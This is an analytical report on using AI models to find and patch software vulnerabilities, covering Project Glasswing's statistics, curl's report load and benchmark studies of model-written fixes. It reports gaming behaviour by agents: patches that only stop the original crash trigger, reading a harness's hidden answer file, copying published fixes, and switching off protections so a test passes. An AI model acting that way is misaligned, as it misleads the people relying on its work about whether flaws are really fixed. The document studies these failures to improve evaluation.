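Research on how much code a model should see is hard to interpret, partly because much of it concerns older technology. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities with models and found that eight used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer, a limit current language models do not have. Many vulnerable functions are longer than that, so the model may never have received the faulty lines. *VulnScout-C* (2026) describes how these small detectors also miss problems when a program reserves memory in one place and releases it more than 512 tokens later.

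Long functions do not seem to be a problem in themselves. *SoK* (2025) found that models did better on functions of 90 lines or more than on short ones, and that the flaw's position within the function made no difference. A longer function may contain more of the evidence needed to judge it.

The evidence on giving models code from elsewhere in the system is mixed. *ChainVul* (2026) tested models on flaws that depend on other code and supplied the code along the chain leading to each flaw's cause. This improved the models' F1 by 7.5 to 13.0%. F1 combines recall (the share of flaws a model finds) with precision (the share of its reports that are real). Choosing the right chain is much easier when the flaw is already known, so a team looking for unknown flaws will probably see a smaller gain.

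*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found that adding the functions before and after the one under review did not consistently help. But its accuracy and F1 figures are related exactly as they would be if every function in the test were vulnerable. On such a test, a model that called everything vulnerable would score perfectly. The test also could not measure whether context prevents false alarms, which is one of the main reasons to supply it.

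In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) studied the question using a working program whose flaws were not public. They gave four models a minimal prompt, then a detailed one that listed kinds of flaw and common reasons for false alarms. In further runs, they added either a call graph or a bulk selection of the project's documents and settings. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

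| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and call graph | Detailed prompt and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 | 69.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 | 17.5 |

The paper's main comparison is between the minimal prompt and the call-graph runs. In that comparison, Gemma, the smallest model, nearly doubled its findings and GPT-5.5 gained nothing. However, the call-graph runs also used a more detailed prompt. Compared with the detailed prompt alone, the call graph helped only Gemma, and the bulk documents helped no model.

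The evidence is too weak to conclude that call graphs do harm. GLM's runs with the detailed prompt cost about $71 each, against $24 with the call graph, so they may simply have done more work. Each cell had only two runs, and a model's results could shift by a third from one run to the next. The call graph did cut GPT-5.5's share of false or unresolved reports slightly, from 6.5% to 5.3%.

Which code the model is given seems to matter more than how much. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) therefore has a model summarise each caller and each called function, noting for example whether data comes from a user and whether anything has checked it. The model then judges which of these functions are relevant.

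### Whether the model or the harness matters more

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it cited flaws the model had found in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. If a good harness could get the same results from a cheap model, restricting one model would achieve less, and a security team could spend its money differently.

Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the harness matters more. He founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. AISLE showed eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw and told them that it handled data from the network. All eight found that the function copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The OpenBSD flaw is subtler and depends on how the code compares very large numbers. Only one of the eight worked it out completely,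 although AISLE had told them to consider that behaviour.

After a reader asked about the repaired FreeBSD function, AISLE ran six models on it three times each. Only one correctly classified it as safe every time, and three reported a vulnerability in every run. A model that flags the code both before and after the repair has not shown that it understands the flaw.

Semgrep, the company behind the scanner that Zhang tried, left out the hints in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and ran each model eight times. No model fully described either flaw. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in two runs and missed in the other six. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting a different problem.

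Semgrep then removed the rest of the file and supplied only the faulty function. This made an enormous difference for the FreeBSD flaw, whose nature Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now recognised in all eight runs. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Semgrep's summary is that no model found the flaws without extremely revealing hints, which understates how well the models did on the FreeBSD flaw.

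However, both companies pointed the models at code they already knew was flawed. Finding the right function among thousands is much of the work, and AISLE did it for the models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, adds that the FreeBSD flaw is a textbook type and that AISLE has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Semgrep also has a commercial interest, since it recommends narrowing the search with an ordinary scanner before using a model.

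AISLE responded with a harder test. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a simple scanner that goes through every file. A cheap model writes notes on where outside data enters the file, a second request looks for flaws, and each finding then goes through several rounds of review aimed at rejecting it. On the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs with nano-analyzer, compared with two out of eight in Semgrep's test of the same model. This is good evidence for the harness, but AISLE knew the flaw when it designed the scanner, and Semgrep gave full credit only if the flaw was the model's main finding.

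AISLE then scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, without telling the model where to look. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. People using coding assistants examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. All of AISLE's work for the article, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model usage.

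Finding new bugs answers the objection about known flaws, at least for simple types of bug. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort also reports that AISLE's full system found three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities after Anthropic had finished its scan. But nobody knows how many of the unexamined findings were false or how many flaws the scanner missed. Fort expects nano-analyzer to miss many of the complex flaws that AISLE has found by other means, and does not claim that it rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

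The amount of instruction a model needs also changes as models improve. PentesterLab reported in August 2026 that the security company Winfunc had found six flaws in the web server NGINX with the open models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. According to the report, Winfunc was removing its detailed instructions on how to trace data and review findings because newer models could manage without them. Small models still need such help. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* got incomplete results when it gave a local Gemma model one large prompt, but got usable findings after splitting the same work into six small tasks.

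A better model can therefore replace the part of the harness that teaches it how to reason, but not the part that gets it to the right place in the system. PentesterLab describes an agent, built by Joseph Thacker and a colleague, that at one point used 80% of its tokens trying to log in to websites. Its biggest improvement came from a separate computer that kept it logged in, so it could reach flaws that let one user see another's data.

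For a small project, a team can have a model read every file and then let an agent follow connections between files. Adding a second model often helps more than refining the prompt for the first. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 security flaws across 24 combinations of model and harness. The best combination found 60% of them in two runs, and 14% were each found by only one combination.

### Facts a person must supply

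Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that a flaw in the code may already have a remedy outside it, such as a login check on another server, and that models tend to overstate severity when they cannot see such protections. Configuration files in the repository may describe some of them, but the company may run the software differently. Someone who knows the system should write down:

- who can reach the software, and which optional features are on
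- what protects it from outside, and whether any route goes around that protection
- which version runs on each machine, and with which settings
- who the users are, what each group may see or change, and which of them might be hostile
- the business rules, such as who may approve a refund and up to what amount
- what data the system holds, and which leak or outage would do the most harm
- which other systems trust this one, and what its passwords give access to
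- which weaknesses the owner has decided to accept, and why
- how attackers have got in before, including in incidents the company never made public
- how to build and test the software if the written instructions no longer work, which matters again when a model writes a fix
- who supplied each of these answers and when, so that a reviewer can recheck an old one before using it to dismiss a finding

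## Checking the vulnerabilities a model reports

Once these facts are written down, a reviewer can start checking the model's findings. Starting with the checks that take the least work leaves fewer findings for the ones that take more. A team can also reject vague findings at the start. According to SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, a team should work on a finding only if it comes with a small input that triggers the flaw, a failing test, or an argument that traces untrusted data to a dangerous operation.

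### Six checks in order

The first step is to remove duplicates. Two reports describe the same flaw if one repair would fix both, which can't be determined from the title or the place of the crash. For example, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists a finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, whose title points to a line in the memory checker's own code. Quite different flaws could make the program stop at that line. A reviewer can compare the causes, or repair one flaw on a test copy and see whether the other proof of concept still works. Reviewers may need to check for duplicates again after reproducing the flaws. In November Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws because many were duplicates of its own findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

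A reviewer should reproduce the reported flaw on an isolated machine, using an untouched copy of the current release with its normal settings, because the model may have switched off a protection to make its own test work. The evidence is good if the proof of concept triggers the flaw repeatedly and a harmless input does not. A missing permission check causes no crash, so the reviewer has to show the unauthorized access itself, for example that one test customer can read another's invoice. If the attempt fails, the finding remains unresolved, because some flaws depend on timing or an unusual setting.

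The next step is to confirm that an attacker can reach the flaw. The best evidence is a test that triggers the flaw from where an attacker would start, for example by sending a file from an ordinary customer's account.

A crash shows that a program stopped, but it doesn't prove that the program has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone do something they are not permitted to do. If a person crashes an image converter on their own laptop by opening a damaged photo, they harm nobody else. The same crash on a website that converts strangers' photos may let any visitor take the service down. Some crashes happen only because the test called a library in a way that its documentation forbids and a real program would avoid. A crash can also be a sign of a more serious problem, such as a memory error that an attacker could use to run their own code.

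The reviewer then reassesses severity, starting from what the proof of concept achieved. The rating also depends on what access the attacker needs first and how many installations have the risky feature turned on. If the model predicts a takeover but its test produced only a crash, the reviewer has to decide whether an attacker could plausibly turn the crash into a takeover. SRLabs recommends leaving severity ratings to people, because they depend on system context.

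The reviewer then looks for an existing fix in the project's latest code, bug tracker and published advisories. The strongest evidence of one is that the proof of concept fails on the latest version and works again when the reviewer removes the suspected fix. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, noticed that several patches on Anthropic's list were older than Anthropic's reports. AISLE had also found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

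The last step is to write the report. It should open with a short paragraph, written by a person, on what an attacker could do. It can then list the affected version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the reasons for the severity rating and anything still uncertain. The report is good enough if a colleague who has seen nothing else can use it to trigger the flaw.

An agent in a sandbox can do much of the work of reproducing vulnerabilities and searching for fixes unsupervised, because someone can check the results by rerunning them. Judging whether an attacker can reach a vulnerability and how severe it is requires a person who knows how people use the software.

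### Project Glasswing's results

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic has also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows the scan's results as of 22 May, as reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

| Findings | Number | Share of those checked |
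|---|---|---|
| Candidates of every severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | |
| Checked by people, out of the 6,202 | 1,752 | |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Six outside security firms did nearly all of the checking. Of the reports checked, 90.6% were real (the true-positive rate) and 165 were false. The model was worse at judging severity. It overrated 493 of the real flaws, nearly a third.

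Anthropic projected from this sample that the scan had already turned up nearly 3,900 serious flaws. It applied the 62.4% to everything the model had rated high or critical:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,873

The projection assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. Anthropic did not say that it chose the sample at random. If the firms began with the clearest or most alarming reports, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. At half the confirmation rate for the unchecked findings, the total would be about 2,480. The unchecked findings may also contain more duplicates. But the projection leaves out any serious flaws among the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low.

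By then Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches because maintainers don't announce every fix. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers.

The latest totals, from 2 November, cover flaws of all severities, so they aren't comparable with the 75 out of 530. A mailing-list message by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, gives matching totals for May of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629, so the share patched rose from 6% to 12%. The number of candidates had grown to 37,966. People had reviewed only 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 of those (94.2%) to be real.

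The 94.2% is less impressive than it looks because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the code never runs in normal use. It also doesn't cover the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the same outside check.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It compares the 217 fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 candidates. But Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws, so maintainers could not have fixed the others in response. VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because disclosure is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*,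 compared the criticism with Anthropic's figures and concluded that only part of it holds up. Outsiders also can't count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

VulnCheck's claim about duplicates is better supported. Anthropic's ledger had two entries marked as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Much of the increase probably came from Anthropic cleaning up its list, but maintainers had already received many of the duplicate reports.

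### What happened at curl

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a program and library built into phones, cars and televisions to transfer data over the internet. His posts describe how the vulnerability reports sent to curl changed as models improved.

In April 2019 curl began paying rewards for vulnerabilities. Of the first 477 reports, 73 (15.4%) described real vulnerabilities, 92 described other bugs, and 311 described neither. The team could dismiss most of the bad reports in minutes. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* says that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025. By July of that year about a fifth of submissions were obviously machine-written junk, but they were long and plausible enough that disproving them took real effort. Each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each, and some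 members had only three hours a week for curl.

The rewards ended on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. Stenberg hoped that ending them would give people less reason to report invented flaws.

By April the invented flaws had largely disappeared, but the number of reports had doubled from its 2025 level. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of real vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%. Ending the rewards may have helped, but it can't explain the rise in volume. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same thing, which suggests that better models were the main cause.

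In May someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for the project. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing, since earlier AI tools had led to two or three hundred fixes. He also acknowledged that those tools had easier bugs to find. Mythos scanned the code after those fixes, so the results are a poor comparison between models.

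At the end of October curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service through which Anthropic sends projects vulnerability reports that no person has reviewed. The first email arrived on 5 November and contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three of the other reports weren't about bugs, and following the advice in the last one would have created the flaw it described.

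The true-positive rate for that email was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting any real bug. The second figure is close to Anthropic's rate from May, although the security firms were supposed to be counting vulnerabilities. The curl team had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. A quoted rate therefore means little without a definition of "real" and the name of whoever applied it.

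### When real flaws are rare

The rate also depends on how many flaws the code contains. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and a model flags 90% of those with a flaw and 2% of those without one. Suppose each report takes three people an hour each, which is within the range Stenberg gives.

| | Neglected program | Well-kept program | Well-kept program, with a reproduction test |
|---|---|---|---|
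| Functions with a flaw | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Real flaws reported | 450 | 18 | 18 |
| False reports | 190 | 200 | 20 |
| True-positive rate | 70% | 8% | 47% |
| Reviewer hours | 1,920 | 654 | 114 |
| Hours per real flaw | 4 | 36 | 6 |

The model performs equally well in the first two columns. But the well-kept program has far fewer flaws to find and slightly more sound functions that the model could wrongly flag, so false reports far outnumber real ones. Reviewers then spend almost a full working week for each real flaw they find. A rate measured on a thousand assorted projects is therefore a poor guide to a project like curl. For the same reason, the rate tends to fall on any project that keeps fixing what the model finds.

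The last column adds an automatic reproduction test that removes nine out of ten false reports and keeps every real one, which would save 540 hours. In practice, such a test will also reject some genuine flaws, so a team should check a small random sample of its rejections.

A team can make the same estimate before it buys a scanning service by running a trial on part of its own code. It needs the number of reports, the share that turned out to be real, and the average time spent checking a report. If checking takes 36 hours per real flaw, the service may still be worthwhile for software that runs on every phone, but perhaps not for a minor internal tool.

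### What a clean scan leaves out

Reviewers can catch a model's false reports by checking them. They can't catch missed flaws this way, because there is no report to check.

The Mythos scan of curl yielded one minor vulnerability and no memory-safety flaws. Stenberg expected more to turn up, and reports of suspected flaws arrived while he was still drafting his post. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was there during the scan. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced 22 more fixes in October, including one for the project's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Some of those 22 flaws may have entered the code after the scan.

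A model can miss a real flaw by overlooking it, or by finding it and then rejecting it because it isn't certain enough. Stenberg guessed that the Mythos scan had a high threshold for reporting bugs, because almost none of the roughly twenty ordinary bugs it listed were false positives. A higher threshold saves reviewers time but leaves more flaws unreported.

Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much models miss. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. At that rate, models could still miss about one flaw in seven. The benchmark also contains only flaws that have already been found, and undiscovered ones may be harder to find.

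A team can get a better estimate for its own code by planting known flaws. Someone who won't run the scan adds them to a separate copy of the program by undoing old security fixes or writing new flaws. The team then scans the copy with the usual settings and counts how many planted flaws the model reports.

Suppose the model reports 14 of 20 planted flaws, or 70%. If the same scan found seven real flaws, the program probably contains about ten, since 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10, and the scan missed about three. Because 20 is a small sample, the model's long-run detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would put the total number of real flaws between about 8 and 15.

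The same test helps to interpret a scan that reports no flaws. A scan that finds 70% of flaws will miss a program's only flaw 30% of the time. If the program has three flaws, the scan will miss all of them about 3% of the time, assuming the misses are independent. They often aren't, because a model that misunderstands a permission rule will probably miss every breach of it.

If the planted flaws are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will make the scan look better than it is. A model may recognise a famous old flaw from its training data, and an agent that can read the project's change history may find the fix. New flaws avoid both problems but take longer to write. The planted flaws should also cover the kinds of mistake the project makes. By Stenberg's count, a programming language that prevents memory errors would probably have avoided only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities curl had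 confirmed in 2026 by November, so planting only memory errors would not show how well the model finds the other kinds. Repaired versions of old flaws are also worth adding, because some models flag those too, as AISLE found with FreeBSD. Afterwards the team must delete the copy so that none of the planted flaws reaches users.

### The load on maintainers

Better reports have made maintainers' work harder in one respect, because a detailed and plausible report needs a proper investigation. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (May 2026) that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending almost all his days verifying claims, judging their importance, writing patches, working out when each flaw had entered the code and drafting advisories. His wife had begun to worry about his hours. Anthropic heard similar complaints through Glasswing, and some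 maintainers asked it to report more slowly so they had time to design fixes.

One reply is that the flaws exist whether or not anyone reports them, and that attackers can use similar tools. Stenberg agrees, and thinks that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would betray curl's users. He also thinks other people would probably have reported OSS Scanner's 45 findings anyway. If so, one considerate reporter can do little to reduce the number of reports. The argument is weaker for the most far-fetched reports, which depend on combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. Stenberg doesn't think issuing formal advisories for those helps users.

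Anthropic's first approach was to have people check findings before sending them to maintainers. This spares maintainers many false reports, but is slow. By October, people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. VulnCheck warns that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

OSS Scanner avoids the wait by skipping human review. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to maintainers. It does, but only to those who sign up, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. Even projects that choose to join may regret it. When Stenberg wrote about curl's 45 findings, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and he said the project might reconsider taking part if later findings were just as trivial.

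Maintainers have also asked for money. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work in August. Such credits normally pay for using models, whereas Stenberg had asked companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers.

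Some projects now limit the vulnerability reports they accept. The curl team accepted none in July 2026, and its members felt relieved within days. As the pause ended, Stenberg knew of no harm to users, but it was too early to be sure. Since 26 October the project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help assess and fix them. Attackers can read these reports too, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. Reports of more serious flaws remain private.

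A company that scans the open-source code it depends on can reduce the maintainers' work by finishing all six checks itself, sending the most serious findings first and asking how many the project can handle at a time. It can also offer a fix. OSS Scanner suggested patches for several of its findings in curl, and some were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work out the fix themselves.

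## Accepting a security fix written by a model

When a model suggests a patch along with its report, the maintainer has to check both the patch and the reported flaw. The maintainer can rerun the proof of concept against the patched code, but a patch can pass that test and still be wrong.

### Three fixes for one flaw

Suppose a company's website uses this function to let customers read its published reports:

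```
def read_report(name):
    return open("/srv/reports/" + name).read()
```

In a file path, `..` means the folder above. A customer who asks for `../../etc/passwd` climbs out of the reports folder and reads a system file that lists the server's accounts. A model might propose any of these checks:

```
# Fix A
if name.startswith("../"):
    raise PermissionError

# Fix B
if "/" in name:
    raise PermissionError

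# Fix C
path = os.path.realpath("/srv/reports/" + name)
if not path.startswith("/srv/reports/"):
    raise PermissionError
```

All three fixes block the request in the proof of concept. Fix A leaves the flaw in place, because an attacker can ask for `2026/../../../etc/passwd` instead. Fix B blocks that request too, but stops customers from reading `2026/march.txt`, which the company wants them to read. Fix C works out which file the name leads to and checks that the file is in the reports folder. If the project's tests only read files directly inside that folder, all three fixes pass.

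Even Fix C would break the site if the company kept its older reports on another disk and linked to them from the folder, and the model can't determine from the code whether the company does this.

Real patches go wrong in the same ways. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two limits. The function sometimes mistook other kinds of data for text, so the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed it. PHP's maintainers corrected the condition that decides whether both limits are text. A defensive patch instead raises an error just before the point of the crash if either limit is not text. It passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept by converting the text to a number.

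When fixing a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, an agent wrote something closer to Fix A. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that mruby's compiler packs the arguments of a call into a single list when there are 15 or more. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't pack them. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as the list and read memory it should not have. The maintainers corrected the number, but the agent only added a check where the program had crashed. With the agent's fix, similar calls still crash elsewhere, and if the first argument happens to be a list, the program continues with the wrong data and gives a wrong answer.

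### How often a patch only stops the crash

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University collected 112 old security bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, along with the tests that the maintainers had added with each real fix. They gave an agent the faulty code and a description of the bug. They then rebuilt the program with the agent's patch and ran the proof of concept ten times, since some flaws don't trigger on every run. Next they ran the project's older tests and then the maintainers' new ones. The table shows the share of the 112 patches that passed each check for each of three models in the same harness.

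| Model | Crash stopped | Older tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' new tests. Nearly every patch passed the older tests, so a team that relied on the proof of concept and its existing tests would have accepted most of the bad patches.

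Some of those failures may be valid fixes, because a maintainer's test can be too narrow, for instance by requiring one exact output where another would do. The researchers also ran each model only once, on projects that are probably better maintained than most. But the gap between stopping the crash and passing the new tests is about 30 points or more for all three models, which is too large for a few overly narrow tests to explain.

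Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland studied newer models. They started with SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 repairs that checks only whether the original trigger still causes a crash. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of it. The researchers suspected that the agent was remembering published fixes or adding checks like Fix A, so they designed PatchBench to make both harder.

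PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In each, the correct repair belongs outside the functions that were running when the program crashed, so an agent that only guards the crash site will usually fail. The researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They also checked every reference fix by hand and discarded tasks in which the developers' patch had missed the cause.

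One way to test a patch is to use fuzzers to generate variants of the input that triggers the vulnerability, along with a set of harmless inputs. The patched program has to survive every variant, produce the same output as the reference fix on the harmless inputs, and pass the project's tests.

| Agent | Original trigger stopped | All variants stopped | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
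| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Testing fixes against the original trigger is a poor way even to rank agents. GPT-5 did far better than Gemini 3.5 Flash on that test but solved slightly fewer tasks (both ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness). Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only to 61.5%, and 67 tasks remained unsolved by any agent.

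Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original trigger but failed a later check, and 41 of them added a narrow guard near the crash. Other agents' failures were cruder. Buttercup, a system built for a US government contest in automatic repair, fixed an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

Comparing outputs on harmless inputs caught eighteen Codex patches that had passed every other check. The researchers read all eighteen and found that none properly fixed the flaw.

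The 59% comes from tasks the researchers chose to defeat the most common shortcut, so it doesn't measure success on vulnerabilities in general. In SEC-bench, developers fixed the bug outside the crashing functions in only 92 of the 300 tasks. However, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause unrepaired, which would lower its score on these harder tasks to about 55%.

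### Complex flaws and wrong advice

Researchers at 1Password, the password manager company, tested models on even harder cases. They chose six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between late March and mid-May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes in training. The six included Copy Fail and flaws in Chrome and the Exim mail server. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports that the researchers picked only flaws whose real fix had changed several files, functions or code paths.

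GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts at every flaw, or 6,480 in all. The researchers varied the tools and the instructions, some of which contained wrong advice. They dropped 400 attempts in which the model had gone looking for the real fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the remaining attempts fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but changed something else the program did, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that leaving an attack path open was by far the most common failure in that last group.

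More than a third of the patches that did fix the flaw were fragile. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, passed users' text to an evaluator that could run commands. The proper repair was to use a restricted evaluator, but both models often neutralised certain characters in the text instead. An attacker who finds a character the patch doesn't cover may be able to run commands again. 1Password counts only 17% of all the patches as robust fixes.

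These numbers are low partly because 1Password looked for difficult cases. A missing length check in one function is much easier to repair than Copy Fail, so the results on the six flaws are weak evidence of how well models would fix a flaw that simple. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* also notes that the study left out more capable models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. 1Password acknowledges that its limits on tools and cost may have held the agents back.

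Wrong guidance also lowered the average, and its effect may be the study's most useful finding. *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026) reports the results using a looser measure of success than the clean-fix rate. Models succeeded 65.0% of the time with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance, which they often followed even when their own test results contradicted it. A confident but mistaken explanation in a bug report can therefore be worse than none. Even with correct guidance, only 31% of the patches were clean.

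The grading is harder to trust. Each patch got one grade from the model that wrote it and another from the other model, and the researchers averaged the two. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, collects the problems that the researchers admit in the August version of their paper. The automatic grades matched the researchers' judgment only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, the reference answer was the kernel maintainers' first fix, which contained an off-by-one error (a limit wrong by one) that they soon corrected. Of 783 patches for that flaw, 248 repeated the error, and the graders noticed it in 24 of them.

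If the graders had counted the other 224 as clean, removing them would lower the overall clean rate from 26% to about 22%. Graders can also fail good patches, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the published one. The other two studies judged patches by running programs and also found many that only stopped the original trigger, so this conclusion doesn't depend on 1Password's graders.

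Flyingpenguin also points out, fairly, that 1Password never measured how well people do. The first human fix for Copy Fail was defective. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that novice programmers also write incorrect patches that pass the tests. A model's low score therefore doesn't show that a hurried person would do better.

### Agents that found or remembered the answer

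An agent tested on old flaws may find the published fix, which doesn't exist yet for new flaws. Le and colleagues recreated several ways this can happen. One agent used web search to fetch the real patch within its first four tool calls. Another searched the project's change history and copied an earlier fix for a related bug almost line for line. A third could read the folder where the harness kept its answer file, and its patch was identical to the maintainers'.

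A sensible developer would look through the project's history, so an agent that does so isn't necessarily misbehaving. But it makes the score useless for predicting how the agent will handle a flaw that nobody has fixed. Blocking web search alone doesn't prevent this, since an agent with a command line can download the repaired code another way.

An agent may also have learned the fix during training. On SEC-bench, Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the faulty code and had no tools. The researchers thought the resemblance was probably due to memorisation. It could also arise because many overflows have one natural repair, a length check in an obvious place, which an agent is more likely to find when it can explore the code and run tests. Whatever the cause, close matches almost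 disappeared on PatchBench.

Small changes to the agent's instructions can matter as much as a better model. Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.0 with and without instructions for building and testing each project. On 25 C and C++ bugs, the instructions raised the share of crashes stopped from 72% to 92%, a gain of five bugs, but only two more patches passed the maintainers' new tests. These results come from a single run. The instructions made almost no difference in Go and Rust, where most projects build the same way.

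The form of the proof of concept also mattered. When the researchers gave the agent a readable test program for each Go bug, it stopped 95.2% of the crashes instead of 69.4%, but the share passing the maintainers' new tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. In C and C++, where the proof of concept was usually a file of raw data, providing it changed neither figure. A team should still supply build instructions and a readable proof of concept, because doing so takes little effort, but it shouldn't treat the extra stopped crashes as evidence of better repairs.

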